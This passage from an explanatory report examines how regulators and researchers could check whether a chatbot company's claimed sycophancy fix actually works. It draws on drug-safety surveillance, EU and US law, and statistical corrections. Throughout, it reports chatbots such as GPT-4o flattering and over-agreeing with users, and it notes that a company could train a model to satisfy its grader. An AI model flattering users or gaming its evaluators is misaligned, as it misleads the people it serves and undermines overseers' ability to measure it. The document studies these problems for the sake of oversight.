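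Reporting bias makes a superficial fix look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations with gushing praise, of which people report one in 10,000, and a million with quiet agreement, of which they report one in 100,000. That produces 110 reports. A fix then removes 90% of the gushing praise and none of the quiet agreement, and reports drop to 20. Reports have fallen by 82%, but sycophantic conversations have fallen by only 45%. The reporting rate for each behaviour hasn't changed, but the fix reduced only the one that people report more often.

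### The GPT-5 protest

The launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 produced the opposite error. OpenAI had said that the new model was less sycophantic, and outside tests later supported this. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how the r/ChatGPT forum filled with complaints almost immediately after OpenAI withdrew the older models from the menu without warning. Some users had lost a way of working, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others felt bereaved. One user, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, and praised its "warmth and understanding". By Sunday, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back.

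Complaints therefore rose after a change that had reduced the flaw, because users reported the improvement as a defect. If OpenAI had followed a rule of restoring the previous model whenever complaints surged, it would have brought back the more sycophantic one, as in effect it partly did.

The protest doesn't measure how many people wanted flattery, because OpenAI changed the whole product at once and some of the anger was about the lack of notice. Dai, Garcia and colleagues counted 1,332 complaints that week, about two for every million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Some people who missed GPT-4o may also have lost something good for them, since warmth and sycophancy aren't the same thing.

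Anyone using such complaints to judge a fix has to sort them by content before counting them. A post saying the chatbot has become cold is weak evidence that the change took effect, while one saying it still agrees with everything is evidence that the flaw remains. A post about a broken workflow isn't evidence either way.

### Who can move the count

A few people can greatly change the number of complaints. Dai and colleagues point out that the sycophancy of April 2025 was ideal material for social media because it seemed to affect everyone, was easy to provoke and was funny to share. Some users posted replies to absurd prompts they had written for the purpose. A flaw that affects a small group, or that doesn't fit in a screenshot, may draw no attention. After a fix, the jokes may stop because people have tired of them, or start again because people want to prove the company wrong.

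Organised groups can also file reports in bulk, and in medicine lawyers sometimes do. In the study by Qi and colleagues, lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the reports linking the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil to bone death. The reporting odds ratio was 158 across all reports but 6.3 among those from health professionals, close to the 6.2 in Canada's database. Qi and colleagues could make this comparison only because there was a record of who had filed each report. A chatbot database should likewise record whether the reporter is a user, a relative, a campaigner or a lawyer.

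However, it would be a mistake to dismiss every complaint that follows publicity. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (Tippett and Chen, 2020) compared 412,901 adverse event reports on 28 groups of drugs with the volume of lawyers' television advertising and found no significant relationship. Reports did rise with media coverage, Google searches and FDA actions. Drug companies still argue in court that advertising has inflated the reports against them. In one case over the drug Neurontin, an expert witness shaded four years of a graph and labelled them "publicity bias", but gave no measure of the amount of publicity. An AI company could just as easily blame publicity for the complaints that follow a failed fix.

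The company also controls the complaint form. It can move the button, add "too agreeable" to a menu of reasons, or ask for feedback after every tenth reply, and any of these changes could alter the number of complaints in the same week as a fix. An outsider who relies on complaint counts should keep dated screenshots of the form and treat the counts before and after a redesign as separate series.

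### Correcting the count

The easiest correction uses control categories, which are kinds of complaint that the fix should not affect. If publicity makes people complain more about everything, complaints about unrelated problems such as faulty arithmetic should rise too. Suppose sycophancy reports rise from 100 to 120, a factor of 1.2, while arithmetic reports rise from 200 to 600, a factor of 3. Dividing 1.2 by 3 gives 0.4, which recovers the true 60% fall. This division also cancels out a change in total use, if the change affects both kinds of complaint equally.

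The method is accurate only if publicity raises both kinds of complaint by the same factor, and judging by the New Zealand data, it may not. MacKrill and colleagues tracked three control symptoms that the television reports never mentioned. Reports of these rose roughly 11-, 24- and 35-fold, but reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts did mention, rose 60-fold. Dividing by the controls would still have left an apparent 1.7- to 5.7-fold increase, even though the drug had not changed. (The baselines were only one or two reports in five months, so these factors are very rough.) Good controls are also hard to find. Retraining a model to flatter less might change its arithmetic too, which would make complaints about arithmetic a poor control. Retraining can't affect billing, but news about flattery may not lead more people to complain about billing. Using several controls at least makes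 it possible to see how much the results vary.

Bounding the change in a flaw's true rate requires less data than estimating it exactly. If the analyst assumes that the chance of reporting changed by a factor between *L* and *U*, and reports per conversation changed by a factor *r*, then the true rate changed by a factor between *r*/*U* and *r*/*L*. For example, if reports rose by 20% and people became between one and four times as likely to report, the true change could be anywhere from a 70% fall to a 20% rise. But if reports fell by 80% and people were at least half as likely to report as before, the true rate fell by at least 60%. Bounds are therefore most useful when the change in reports is large.

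The result depends on choosing *L* and *U* honestly. According to Drug and Device Law Blog's *adverse event reporting by numbers* (2008), a study of statins found that publicity could more than double reporting for a single drug, far below the 18-fold jump for rosiglitazone. Researchers can sometimes measure reporting directly. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per dose sold with the reactions per dose that researchers found by actively looking for them. Outsiders could follow a few hundred chatbot users in the same way, but if people report one in 33,000 sycophantic conversations, a group that small would probably file no reports.

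Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. If one list has *n*₁ cases, another has *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. With 300 people on a complaints website, 200 on Reddit and 30 on both, the estimated total is 2,000 people. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other, that the analyst can match people across the lists, and that everyone affected has some chance of appearing on each.

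All three assumptions look doubtful for sycophancy. Reddit users are often anonymous. People who never notice the flattery will be on neither list, so the method can at best estimate how many people noticed it. A change in reporting habits can also look like a fix. If a scandal prompts more people to complain in both places, and the overlap grows from 30 to 60 while the lists stay the same length, the estimate halves to 1,000 even if just as many people are affected.

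Organisers can survey a random panel of users every month instead of waiting for people to come forward. They ask the same people the same questions, whatever is in the news. Questions alone would miss flattery that people didn't notice, so panel members should also donate conversations, chosen at random from their history, for independent graders to score. This is the best of these remedies because it is the only one that can reach contented users. It assumes that people who agree to take part resemble those who refuse, that they don't drop out because of the fix, and that they don't talk to the chatbot differently when they know someone may read the conversation.

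A donation panel also needs a lot of people. In Anthropic's sample, only about 3.8% of conversations were requests for personal guidance, so a panel would have to donate about 26,000 random conversations to yield 1,000 of them. A panel of 5,000 people would be too small to study rarer problems. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which implies three or four such people in a panel of that size.

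## Access to company usage records

OpenAI and Anthropic already hold hundreds of millions of conversations, while a donation panel would struggle to collect a few thousand of the right kind. The companies' servers presumably also record the date of each reply and the model that wrote it. Only these usage records can show the total amount of use, which complaints lack, and how often a behavior occurs outside a tester's own prompts. They also cover people who enjoy flattery or never notice it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit posts can't support claims about absolute prevalence without data on how people use ChatGPT.

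### Vioxx and the law of 2007

The American system for using medical records in this way grew partly out of the failure to act sooner on the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), which Merck began selling in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published the next year, 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, and the trial had no placebo group, so nobody could rule that out.

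The FDA could ask for a trial to settle the question, but it generally could not require one after approving a drug. The answer came from a trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on a placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

Spontaneous reports had been of little help because heart attacks are common among older people, and a doctor whose 65-year-old patient had one would seldom have suspected a painkiller. Medical records were more useful because they covered everyone, whether or not a doctor suspected anything. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues studied 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente in California, whose records included both prescriptions and diagnoses. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000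 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Congress responded to Vioxx and other cases with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which let the FDA require studies after approval and order changes to a drug's label. The FDA can order a study only if spontaneous reports and routine surveillance can't answer the question, and a clinical trial only if a study can't answer it either. The Act also required the agency to build a system for this surveillance, with access to data on 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012 (Sentinel Coordinating Center, 2016). The FDA launched it as the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008. *Design considerations, architecture, and use of the Mini-Sentinel distributed data system* reports that the pilot covered about 99 million health plan members by July 2011.

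### How a Sentinel query works

Sentinel's partners are insurers, hospital groups and other health organisations, and each keeps its own patients' files instead of adding them to a central store. As the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains, every partner first converts its records into a shared format and removes or masks details that directly identify patients. The partners then receive the FDA's question as a computer program, run it on their own machines, and send de-identified results to a central office. The FDA might learn that 200 of 40,000 new users of a drug had a stomach bleed within three months, without seeing anyone's file.

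Whenever a partner updates its records, the central office also runs a program that checks for missing values and tables, then for contradictions between tables. Staff compare the results with the previous update, and the partner has to explain anything odd before staff approve the data.

Knowing how many people use a product can change how reports of harm are interpreted, as happened with the blood thinner dabigatran. After its approval in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Sentinel's pilot compared new users of dabigatran with new users of the older drug warfarin and found that bleeding was more common with warfarin. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding with the new drug. The pilot corrected for this reporting bias but did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, and a later FDA study of older people found more stomach and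 bowel bleeding with dabigatran.

Sentinel's data holders, such as insurers, didn't make the drugs, so they have little reason to hide side effects. In a similar system for chatbots, the company holding the chat logs would also have built the model and announced the fix, so the system would need protection against cheating as well as error.

### The same design for chat logs

A regulator, or an auditor with legal authority, would begin by writing down the exact question to be answered. It might ask in what share of conversations about personal conflicts the model endorses conduct it should have questioned, and attach examples of borderline cases. It would then choose a grader model and measure the grader's mistakes on conversations that people had already labelled.

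The company would draw a random sample of real conversations from before and after the fix and run the grader on its own machines. It would return only a table of counts showing, for each version, how many conversations it sampled and how many of those the grader flagged, passed, or failed to process. An inspector would then visit the company, read a small random share of both the flagged and the passed conversations, and correct the counts.

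OpenAI and Anthropic have both used models to grade real traffic, so none of this needs new technology. It differs from their work in who chooses the question and who checks the answer, though a company could still bias every step.

| Step | What the company could do | How the regulator could prevent or detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Argue for a narrow one that covers only what the fix removed | Settle it before the fix, and apply it to both versions |
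| Grader | Train the new model to satisfy it | Regrade part of the sample with a second grader that the company has never seen |
| Dates | Pick an unusually bad week as the baseline | Choose the weeks afterwards, from several months of stored records |
| List of conversations | Leave out deleted chats or the heaviest users | Compare the total with billing and server records, and look for donated conversations |
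| Random draw | Draw ten samples and submit the best | Supply the random numbers after the company has committed to its list |
| Grading | Alter transcripts or results | Rerun the grader on some of the same conversations |
| Counts | Omit failures or report only favourable groups | Prescribe the whole table in advance |

To prevent repeated draws, the regulator would require the company to number every conversation from the period and fix the list by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. After the company publishes the hash, the regulator would announce the random number that determines which conversations are sampled. A company that wanted to hide bad conversations would have to remove them before publishing the hash, without knowing which ones the draw would pick.

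Volunteers could help catch such removals by giving the regulator copies of their own conversations without telling the company. The inspector would then check that these appeared on the list. If the company had left out 5% of all conversations at random, the chance that 60 donated ones would all appear on the list is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the inspector would have about a 95% chance of catching the removal. If the company had removed only one conversation in 1,000, the inspector would need about 3,000 donated ones for the same chance.

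### How many conversations the inspector has to read

As in outside tests, a fix may leave subtle flattery that the grader misses, so the inspector's correction has to include the passed conversations:

true rate = (share flagged × share of flagged that the inspector confirms) + (share passed × share of passed that the inspector finds sycophantic)

Suppose the grader flags 10% of conversations before a fix and 4% after it. The inspector confirms 80% of the flags both times, but also finds sycophancy in 2% of the conversations the grader passed before the fix and 5% of those it passed afterward. The true rate of sycophancy then fell from 9.8% (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) to 8.0% (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.05), a drop of about 18% instead of the 60% in the company's table.

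The precision of this result depends on how many conversations the inspector reads. With 500 flagged and 500 passed conversations from each version, the fall of 1.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the rate might not have fallen at all. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the passed conversations. Reading 3,000 of them from each version instead of 500 would reduce the margin to about one point, but the inspector would then read 7,000 private conversations in total.

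Counts can also identify people. If a table shows one user in a small town who talked about psychosis, a neighbour may be able to guess who it is. The simplest protection is to withhold any count below a minimum, such as 20. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count so that one person's presence or absence makes little difference to the published table. At a fairly strict setting (a privacy parameter of 0.1, with one conversation per user), the noise is typically about 14 either way. That hardly matters for a count of 20,000 flagged conversations, but it would make a count of 12 unusable. Both methods therefore work better for common flaws such as flattery than for the rare conversations about delusions, where the harm and the need for privacy are greatest.

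### What Clio can find

A fixed query counts only what the regulator defined in advance. Anthropic built a system called Clio to discover what people use Claude for without having staff read their chats. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar conversations getting similar numbers, and groups them using k-means clustering. Claude gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups with too few users, and Claude checks the descriptions for private information. In Anthropic's test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy (Tamkin et al., 2024).

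A regulator could ask a company to use a system like Clio to group the conversations that the grader flagged after a fix. The groups might show that the remaining flattery was mostly about business plans, or about users' spiritual gifts, and the next query could measure flattery on each subject separately. Dai and colleagues describe Clio's purpose as finding "unknown unknowns", but point out that a collection of all chats yields different insights from reports of problems that people identify themselves.

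Clio would be a poor way to measure sycophancy directly. A summary such as "the user asks for feedback on a poem" would probably be the same whether Claude was honest about the poem or gushed over it. Clio also discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy, which removes rare failures from its results. Because the company runs the system, an inspector would still have to check a sample of the summaries against the original conversations.

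### What donated and public chats can add

Donated conversations are most useful as a check on the company, because the company doesn't choose them. ChatGPT lets people download their history, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, so donors don't need the company's agreement. Donations can help test whether the company's list is complete and whether the grader makes more mistakes in Polish than in English, or in conversations that run for weeks.

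Public collections of conversations can help validate a grader before anyone uses it on private data. Chatterji and others did this for their study of ChatGPT use by comparing their classifiers with human judgements on conversations from WildChat. People contributed to WildChat by using a free chatbot on a research site and agreeing to publication. They probably confide less than people using their own accounts in private, and many of the conversations are with models that companies have since retired.

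Neither source can replace the company's records. Researchers can't tell from ten thousand donated chats how many similar chats exist, and donors can delete embarrassing chats before donating. Donors also share private information about people who haven't consented, such as a spouse in a conversation about a failing marriage.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

European law now gives regulators strong powers to inspect AI companies, but mostly for purposes other than checking for sycophancy. Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their use, and to include possible corrective measures in their reports of serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also commit to monitoring their models after release. The Act defines serious incidents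 by their outcomes, such as death or serious harm to someone's health, so a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged might count, but excessive praise for users' business ideas wouldn't. These duties therefore don't let anyone check an ordinary sycophancy fix.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also request any further information it needs to assess compliance, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024).

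*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging that could track the evaluation. The company then could not collect the test prompts or easily identify the tester and provide better answers, which would remove two of an outside tester's main worries.

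The Commission could use these powers to run an excellent side-by-side test of an old and a new model, if the company still had both. But the rules cover access to the model and don't mention users' conversations, so the test would not show how often the model is sycophantic in real use. The Commission would also need to connect sycophancy to a systemic risk or a breach of the Act. The Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but this refers to things like deliberately distorting many people's beliefs, and excessive praise for a user's poems fits that description poorly.

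The AI Office has separate powers over finished products. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, it alone supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT meets both descriptions. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

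*Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* (ai-act-law.eu) allows officials to enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data in any medium, question staff, order a company to keep records, and appoint outside auditors. On a plain reading, "data" could include chat logs, which would give an inspector the access needed to recheck a sample.

But the AI Office may use these powers only to enforce duties under the Act, and none of those duties forbids ordinary sycophancy. The Act does ban manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, which might cover an extreme case. Its duties on "high-risk" systems don't generally cover everyday chat, and the EU has delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). An outsider with good evidence of a breach can complain to the AI Office through a public tool,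 described in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The Office can then use its powers even before opening a formal investigation.

### Whether the Digital Services Act reaches ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act comes much closer to what an outsider needs. It puts extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had disclosed about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI will have to assess risks every year, including risks to users' mental well-being, and submit to independent audits.

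Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers only data that is already public on a service, which is of little use for studying private chats. The second covers non-public data and is open to "vetted" researchers who belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests in the matter, disclose their funding, can protect the data and will publish their results free of charge. Ireland's regulator decides on requests for data from OpenAI, whose main European establishment is in Dublin. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that the regulator sends the company a request on the researcher's behalf.

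A study of a claimed fix, such as a comparison of sycophancy before and after an update, fits the permitted purposes very well. Researchers may study systemic risks and assess the "adequacy, efficiency and impacts" of a company's measures to reduce them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) include serious harm to mental well-being among these risks. According to the *FAQs*, companies should also list their available data, including data about measures against risks, and supply change logs. Researchers may have to work in a secure environment, where they can analyse the data but don't receive a copy.

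The regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to send the request or explain why it can't. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has another 15 to decide. These delays need not ruin a study, because the researcher can ask for old conversations if the company has kept them. A company can object that access would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. The *FAQs* add that commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal.

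It is unclear whether the designation covers ordinary conversation. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web, but many conversations, such as those about a broken friendship or a novel, involve no search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They add that chat could arguably be a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess even if the designation is only for search. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) also reports that the Commission can investigate related systems.

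If the Commission and the Irish regulator accept that argument, vetted researchers could check a sycophancy fix in ChatGPT against real use, which no other current law lets them do. If they limit the duties to search, a researcher might get only the conversations in which ChatGPT consulted the web. The duties apply only from January 2027, so the outcome will be unclear for a while. Early experience elsewhere is discouraging. Germany's regulator had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land. The August designations did not include Claude, so this route doesn't cover Anthropic's fixes.

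### American laws and inquiries

No American law gives researchers comparable access. California's and New York's laws on frontier models address catastrophic risks, so a company could comply without measuring flattery.

Both states also have laws on companion chatbots, which are closer to the subject, but neither law would let anyone check a sycophancy fix. California's requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count isn't adjusted for the number of users, so a rise could mean only that the chatbot had gained users. New York's law requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine, but no annual count.

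The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to answer questions without accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It could in principle also ask for the rates and sample sizes that companies have left out of their announcements. But it usually publishes only a general report, and that can take years. Its report on social media and video companies came out almost four years after it sent the orders.

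The FTC also has an older power that applies directly to claimed fixes. Companies need a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products, and the agency can act against claims that mislead consumers. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, though in tests the tool was only 53% accurate on general text. A statement that a chatbot is "69% less sycophantic" is also a numerical claim about how well a product works. The FTC could demand the evidence behind it, though the agency would first have to show that the statement was likely to matter to customers. An outsider can complain to the FTC, but can't force it to act and can't see the evidence it receives.

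State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and can also demand documents. Georgetown Law mentions a letter from 44 of them to AI executives about harm to children, and letters from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to OpenAI's board. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They asked the companies to let academics and other outside groups audit systems before release and publish the findings without company approval. A verifier would want nearly the same thing, but a letter can't compel an audit. A court order or settlement could, and could also specify the measure and the dates.

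### The case against access, and some replies

Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing names from a transcript doesn't make it anonymous if the text mentions a rare illness, an employer and a daughter's school. Sentinel works mainly with diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, which are far easier to anonymize. If users believe that an inspector may read their chats, some will stop confiding, perhaps including those who most need to be referred for help.

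The query design reduces this risk without removing it. Software grades nearly all the conversations and only counts leave the company, but in the earlier example inspectors still read 7,000 conversations. They could ask those users for consent first, but people who refuse may differ from those who agree, which would make the check less useful. Inspectors could instead read the conversations on the company's premises, under a duty of secrecy, after software had removed obvious identifiers. Other ways of obtaining usage records may be worse for privacy. In late 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, which would reveal far more than a regulator's table of counts.

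The objection about state surveillance is harder to answer. A system that can count sycophantic replies can also count users who ask about abortion or plan a protest, and repeated queries about small areas could help identify them. A government might build the system for safety and later use it for something else. European law limits such reuse. Information that the AI Office collects under Article 75a may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, and regulators may use data obtained under Article 40 only to check compliance with the Digital Services Act.

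Stronger protection would come from publishing every query before it runs, banning questions about users' opinions, and letting the company challenge a query in court. Even then, a query about replies to suicidal users would have to identify which users seem suicidal. These protections would do little in a country without independent courts, and it would be better not to build the system there. Elsewhere, an independent auditor could run the queries and give the government only the published results.

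Trade secrecy is a weaker objection. A count of sycophantic replies reveals little about how a company trains its models. The number of conversations on each subject might interest a competitor, but the auditor could publish rates and margins of error and keep the totals confidential. A company has a better case for protecting its system prompts and filters, but the query doesn't require disclosing them.

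Cost is unlikely to be decisive for a large company. Running the grader on 400,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens each would cost $1,200 at $1 per million tokens. Human reading would cost more. At five minutes each, 7,000 conversations would take one person about 580 hours, or three to four months of full-time work. Building the system and agreeing on definitions would probably cost more than either. A small developer might struggle to pay for this, which is a reason to limit the duty to services with many users, as the Digital Services Act does.

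### Outside auditors and evaluators inside laboratories

Someone from outside the company must be able to check the query, whether a regulator or a private body runs it. Georgetown Law proposed audits that government agencies would ideally carry out and would at least be able to review. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection, or "safe harbors", for outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and colleagues, would give private auditors secure access to companies' non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor must rely on the company's own claims. Most of the evidence so far for claimed sycophancy fixes would rank at or below the bottom of such a scale, because no auditor has examined the underlying records.

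Auditors who visit once a year would miss most fixes, since OpenAI may change ChatGPT's tone several times between visits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators inside laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), as part of proposed legislation for frontier AI companies. A resident evaluator could record which version was running, draw the "before" sample in the week a fix went out, and, if 3% of conversations were missing, ask an engineer why.

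People who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share its point of view. To prevent this, the American nuclear regulator moves the inspectors it stations at power plants to other sites after some years. Both proposals also focus on severe dangers. A resident evaluator hired to look for those could also run a sycophancy query, but only if the job included access to chat logs and the right to publish the counts.

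## Separating the fix from other changes

Suppose an auditor randomly samples a company's chat logs and finds sycophancy in 10% of conversations before a fix and 6.25% after it. Even if the grader is accurate and nobody has cheated, the model may be answering exactly as it did before.

### A fall with no change in behaviour

This can happen if people start using the chatbot for different things. Say that emotional conversations made up 20% of use before the fix, with a sycophancy rate of 30%, and that the rate in all other conversations was 5%. The overall rate was

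0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%

Emotional conversations then drop to 5% of use, perhaps because a rival has launched a popular companion app. The model still flatters people in 30% of them and in 5% of the rest, but the overall rate is now

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.25%

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates in a student town and a retirement town. They solve it by standardisation, calculating the rate in each age group and then applying the same mix of ages to both towns. Here the auditor would apply the old mix, 20% emotional and 80% other, to both periods. The standardised rate is 10% both before and after the fix, so it shows no improvement.

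A change in the mix of conversations can also hide a real fix. If the fix halved both rates, to 15% and 2.5%, while emotional conversations grew from 20% to 60% of use, the overall rate would still be 10%. The standardised rate would correctly fall to 5%.

Such shifts do happen. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use. The effect on a sycophancy rate may be modest. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships, which made up 12% of the total. These figures imply a rate of about 6.8% for all other subjects. If the share of relationship conversations had halved, the overall rate would have dropped to 7.9% without any change in Claude.

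The choice of mix matters when a fix works better in some conversations than in others. Suppose it cuts the sycophancy rate in emotional conversations from 30% to 15% and leaves the rate in other conversations at 5%. Under the old mix, the overall rate falls from 10% to 7%, a reduction of 30%. Under the new mix, it falls from 6.25% to 5.5%, a reduction of 12%. Both figures are correct, so the auditor should choose the mix in advance and publish the rate for each kind of conversation.

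Standardisation can adjust only for recorded differences. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was more sycophantic when they did. If the most argumentative users left after an update, the sycophancy rate within relationship conversations would probably fall, and standardising by subject would not show why.

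### How Europe checked its valproate warnings

When drug regulators restrict a medicine and its use then falls, they also have to ask whether the restriction caused the fall. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains how to evaluate such measures in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2024). It advises companies and regulators to decide beforehand what would count as success, then find out whether the warning reached doctors and patients, whether it changed what they knew and did, and, where possible, whether patients' health improved. It suggests a first evaluation within 12 to 24 months and a full one within four years.

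EMA also wants evaluators to consider other events that might explain a result, such as new clinical guidelines, a pandemic or media attention. They may have to look for unintended effects too, such as patients switching to a drug that is less safe for them. A fix for sycophancy could likewise make a chatbot cold, or send people to a rival that flatters them more.

Valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, shows how hard it is to judge success. About 10% of children exposed to it in the womb are at risk of malformations, and up to 30 to 40% have developmental delays. In late 2014, European regulators warned doctors not to give it to girls or to women who could become pregnant unless other treatments had failed or the patient could not tolerate them. Women who needed it were to use effective contraception.

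Several companies that sell valproate then ran a before-and-after study in five countries, which Toussi, Shlaen and colleagues (2020) report in *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate*. The companies had defined success as a rise in the share of new valproate patients who had already tried another drug. That share rose from 66.4% to 72.4% in the UK and from 81.1% to 84.5% in Sweden, did not change in Germany or Spain, and fell from 48.7% to 40.6% in France. Toussi and colleagues concluded that the measures had limited effect on this outcome.

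The pregnancy figures look better at first. They cover women of childbearing age prescribed valproate in the two countries with the best records.

| Pregnancies per 1,000 woman-years | UK, before and after | Sweden, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to valproate | 16.9, 10.9 | 9.5, 8.0 |
| All pregnancies | 34.3, 22.7 | 21.2, 14.5 |
| Share exposed | 49%, 48% | 45%, 55% |

In the UK, exposed pregnancies fell by 36%, but all pregnancies in the group fell by 34%. A woman in the group who became pregnant was therefore almost as likely as before to have a valproate prescription during the pregnancy. The warnings may still have reduced exposed pregnancies, because they told women to use contraception. But the mix of patients may also have changed. Bellas, Català and colleagues (2025) found in *Secular Trends in the Use of Valproate‐Containing Medicines* that use fell most among younger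 women after 2015, so those still taking it were probably older and less likely to conceive. The 16% fall in Sweden is based on 179 exposed pregnancies before and 77 after, and could easily be due to chance.

A rate among women on valproate also leaves out those who stopped taking it or never started, who may be the restrictions' main success. Bellas and colleagues found that new valproate use among British women fell from 287 to 37 per 100,000 person-years between 2010 and 2019. Over a similar period, the share taking pregabalin rose from about 0.5% to 1.5%, and gabapentin use rose similarly. Some women may have switched to these drugs, although doctors also prescribe them for pain. Because the count starts four years before the restrictions, the fall in valproate use alone can't show how much the restrictions contributed.

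### Allowing for a trend

A simple before-and-after comparison doesn't account for any trend that was already under way. Suppose a chatbot's sycophancy rate falls steadily from 14% to 10% over 20 weeks. The company then announces a fix that does nothing, and the rate keeps falling at the same pace, to 6% after another 20 weeks. The average is 12% before the announcement and 8% after it, so the useless fix appears to have cut sycophancy by a third.

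An interrupted time series avoids this mistake by using many measurements from before and after the change. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum II* (2024) calls it one of the more robust approaches. The standard model is

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*T* + *β*₂*X* + *β*₃*TX* + error

*Y* is the sycophancy rate in a given week. *T* is the number of weeks since the fix, and is negative before it. *X* is 0 before the fix and 1 after it. *β*₀ is the level that the old trend reaches on the day of the fix, and *β*₁ is the slope of that trend. *β*₂ is the immediate jump, and *β*₃ is the change in slope. *T* weeks after the fix, its estimated effect is *β*₂ + *β*₃*T*, the gap between the new trend and a continuation of the old one.

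In the example, *β*₂ and *β*₃ are both zero, which correctly indicates that the fix had no effect. If *β*₂ were −3 and *β*₃ were +0.1, the fix would have cut sycophancy by three percentage points at once, but that reduction would have shrunk to two points after ten weeks and disappeared after 30.

*Valproate utilisation trends among women of childbearing potential in Ireland* (Hughes, Buckley and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar model in which the terms multiply instead of adding. Between January 2014 and December 2019, valproate use fell by 22%, from 2.06 to 1.61 per 1,000 women aged 16 to 44. Regulators issued much stricter rules in April 2018. Use was already falling by about 0.4% a month before then, and it fell by about 0.6% a month afterwards. At that faster pace, use after 20 months would be only about 4% lower than the earlier trend predicted.

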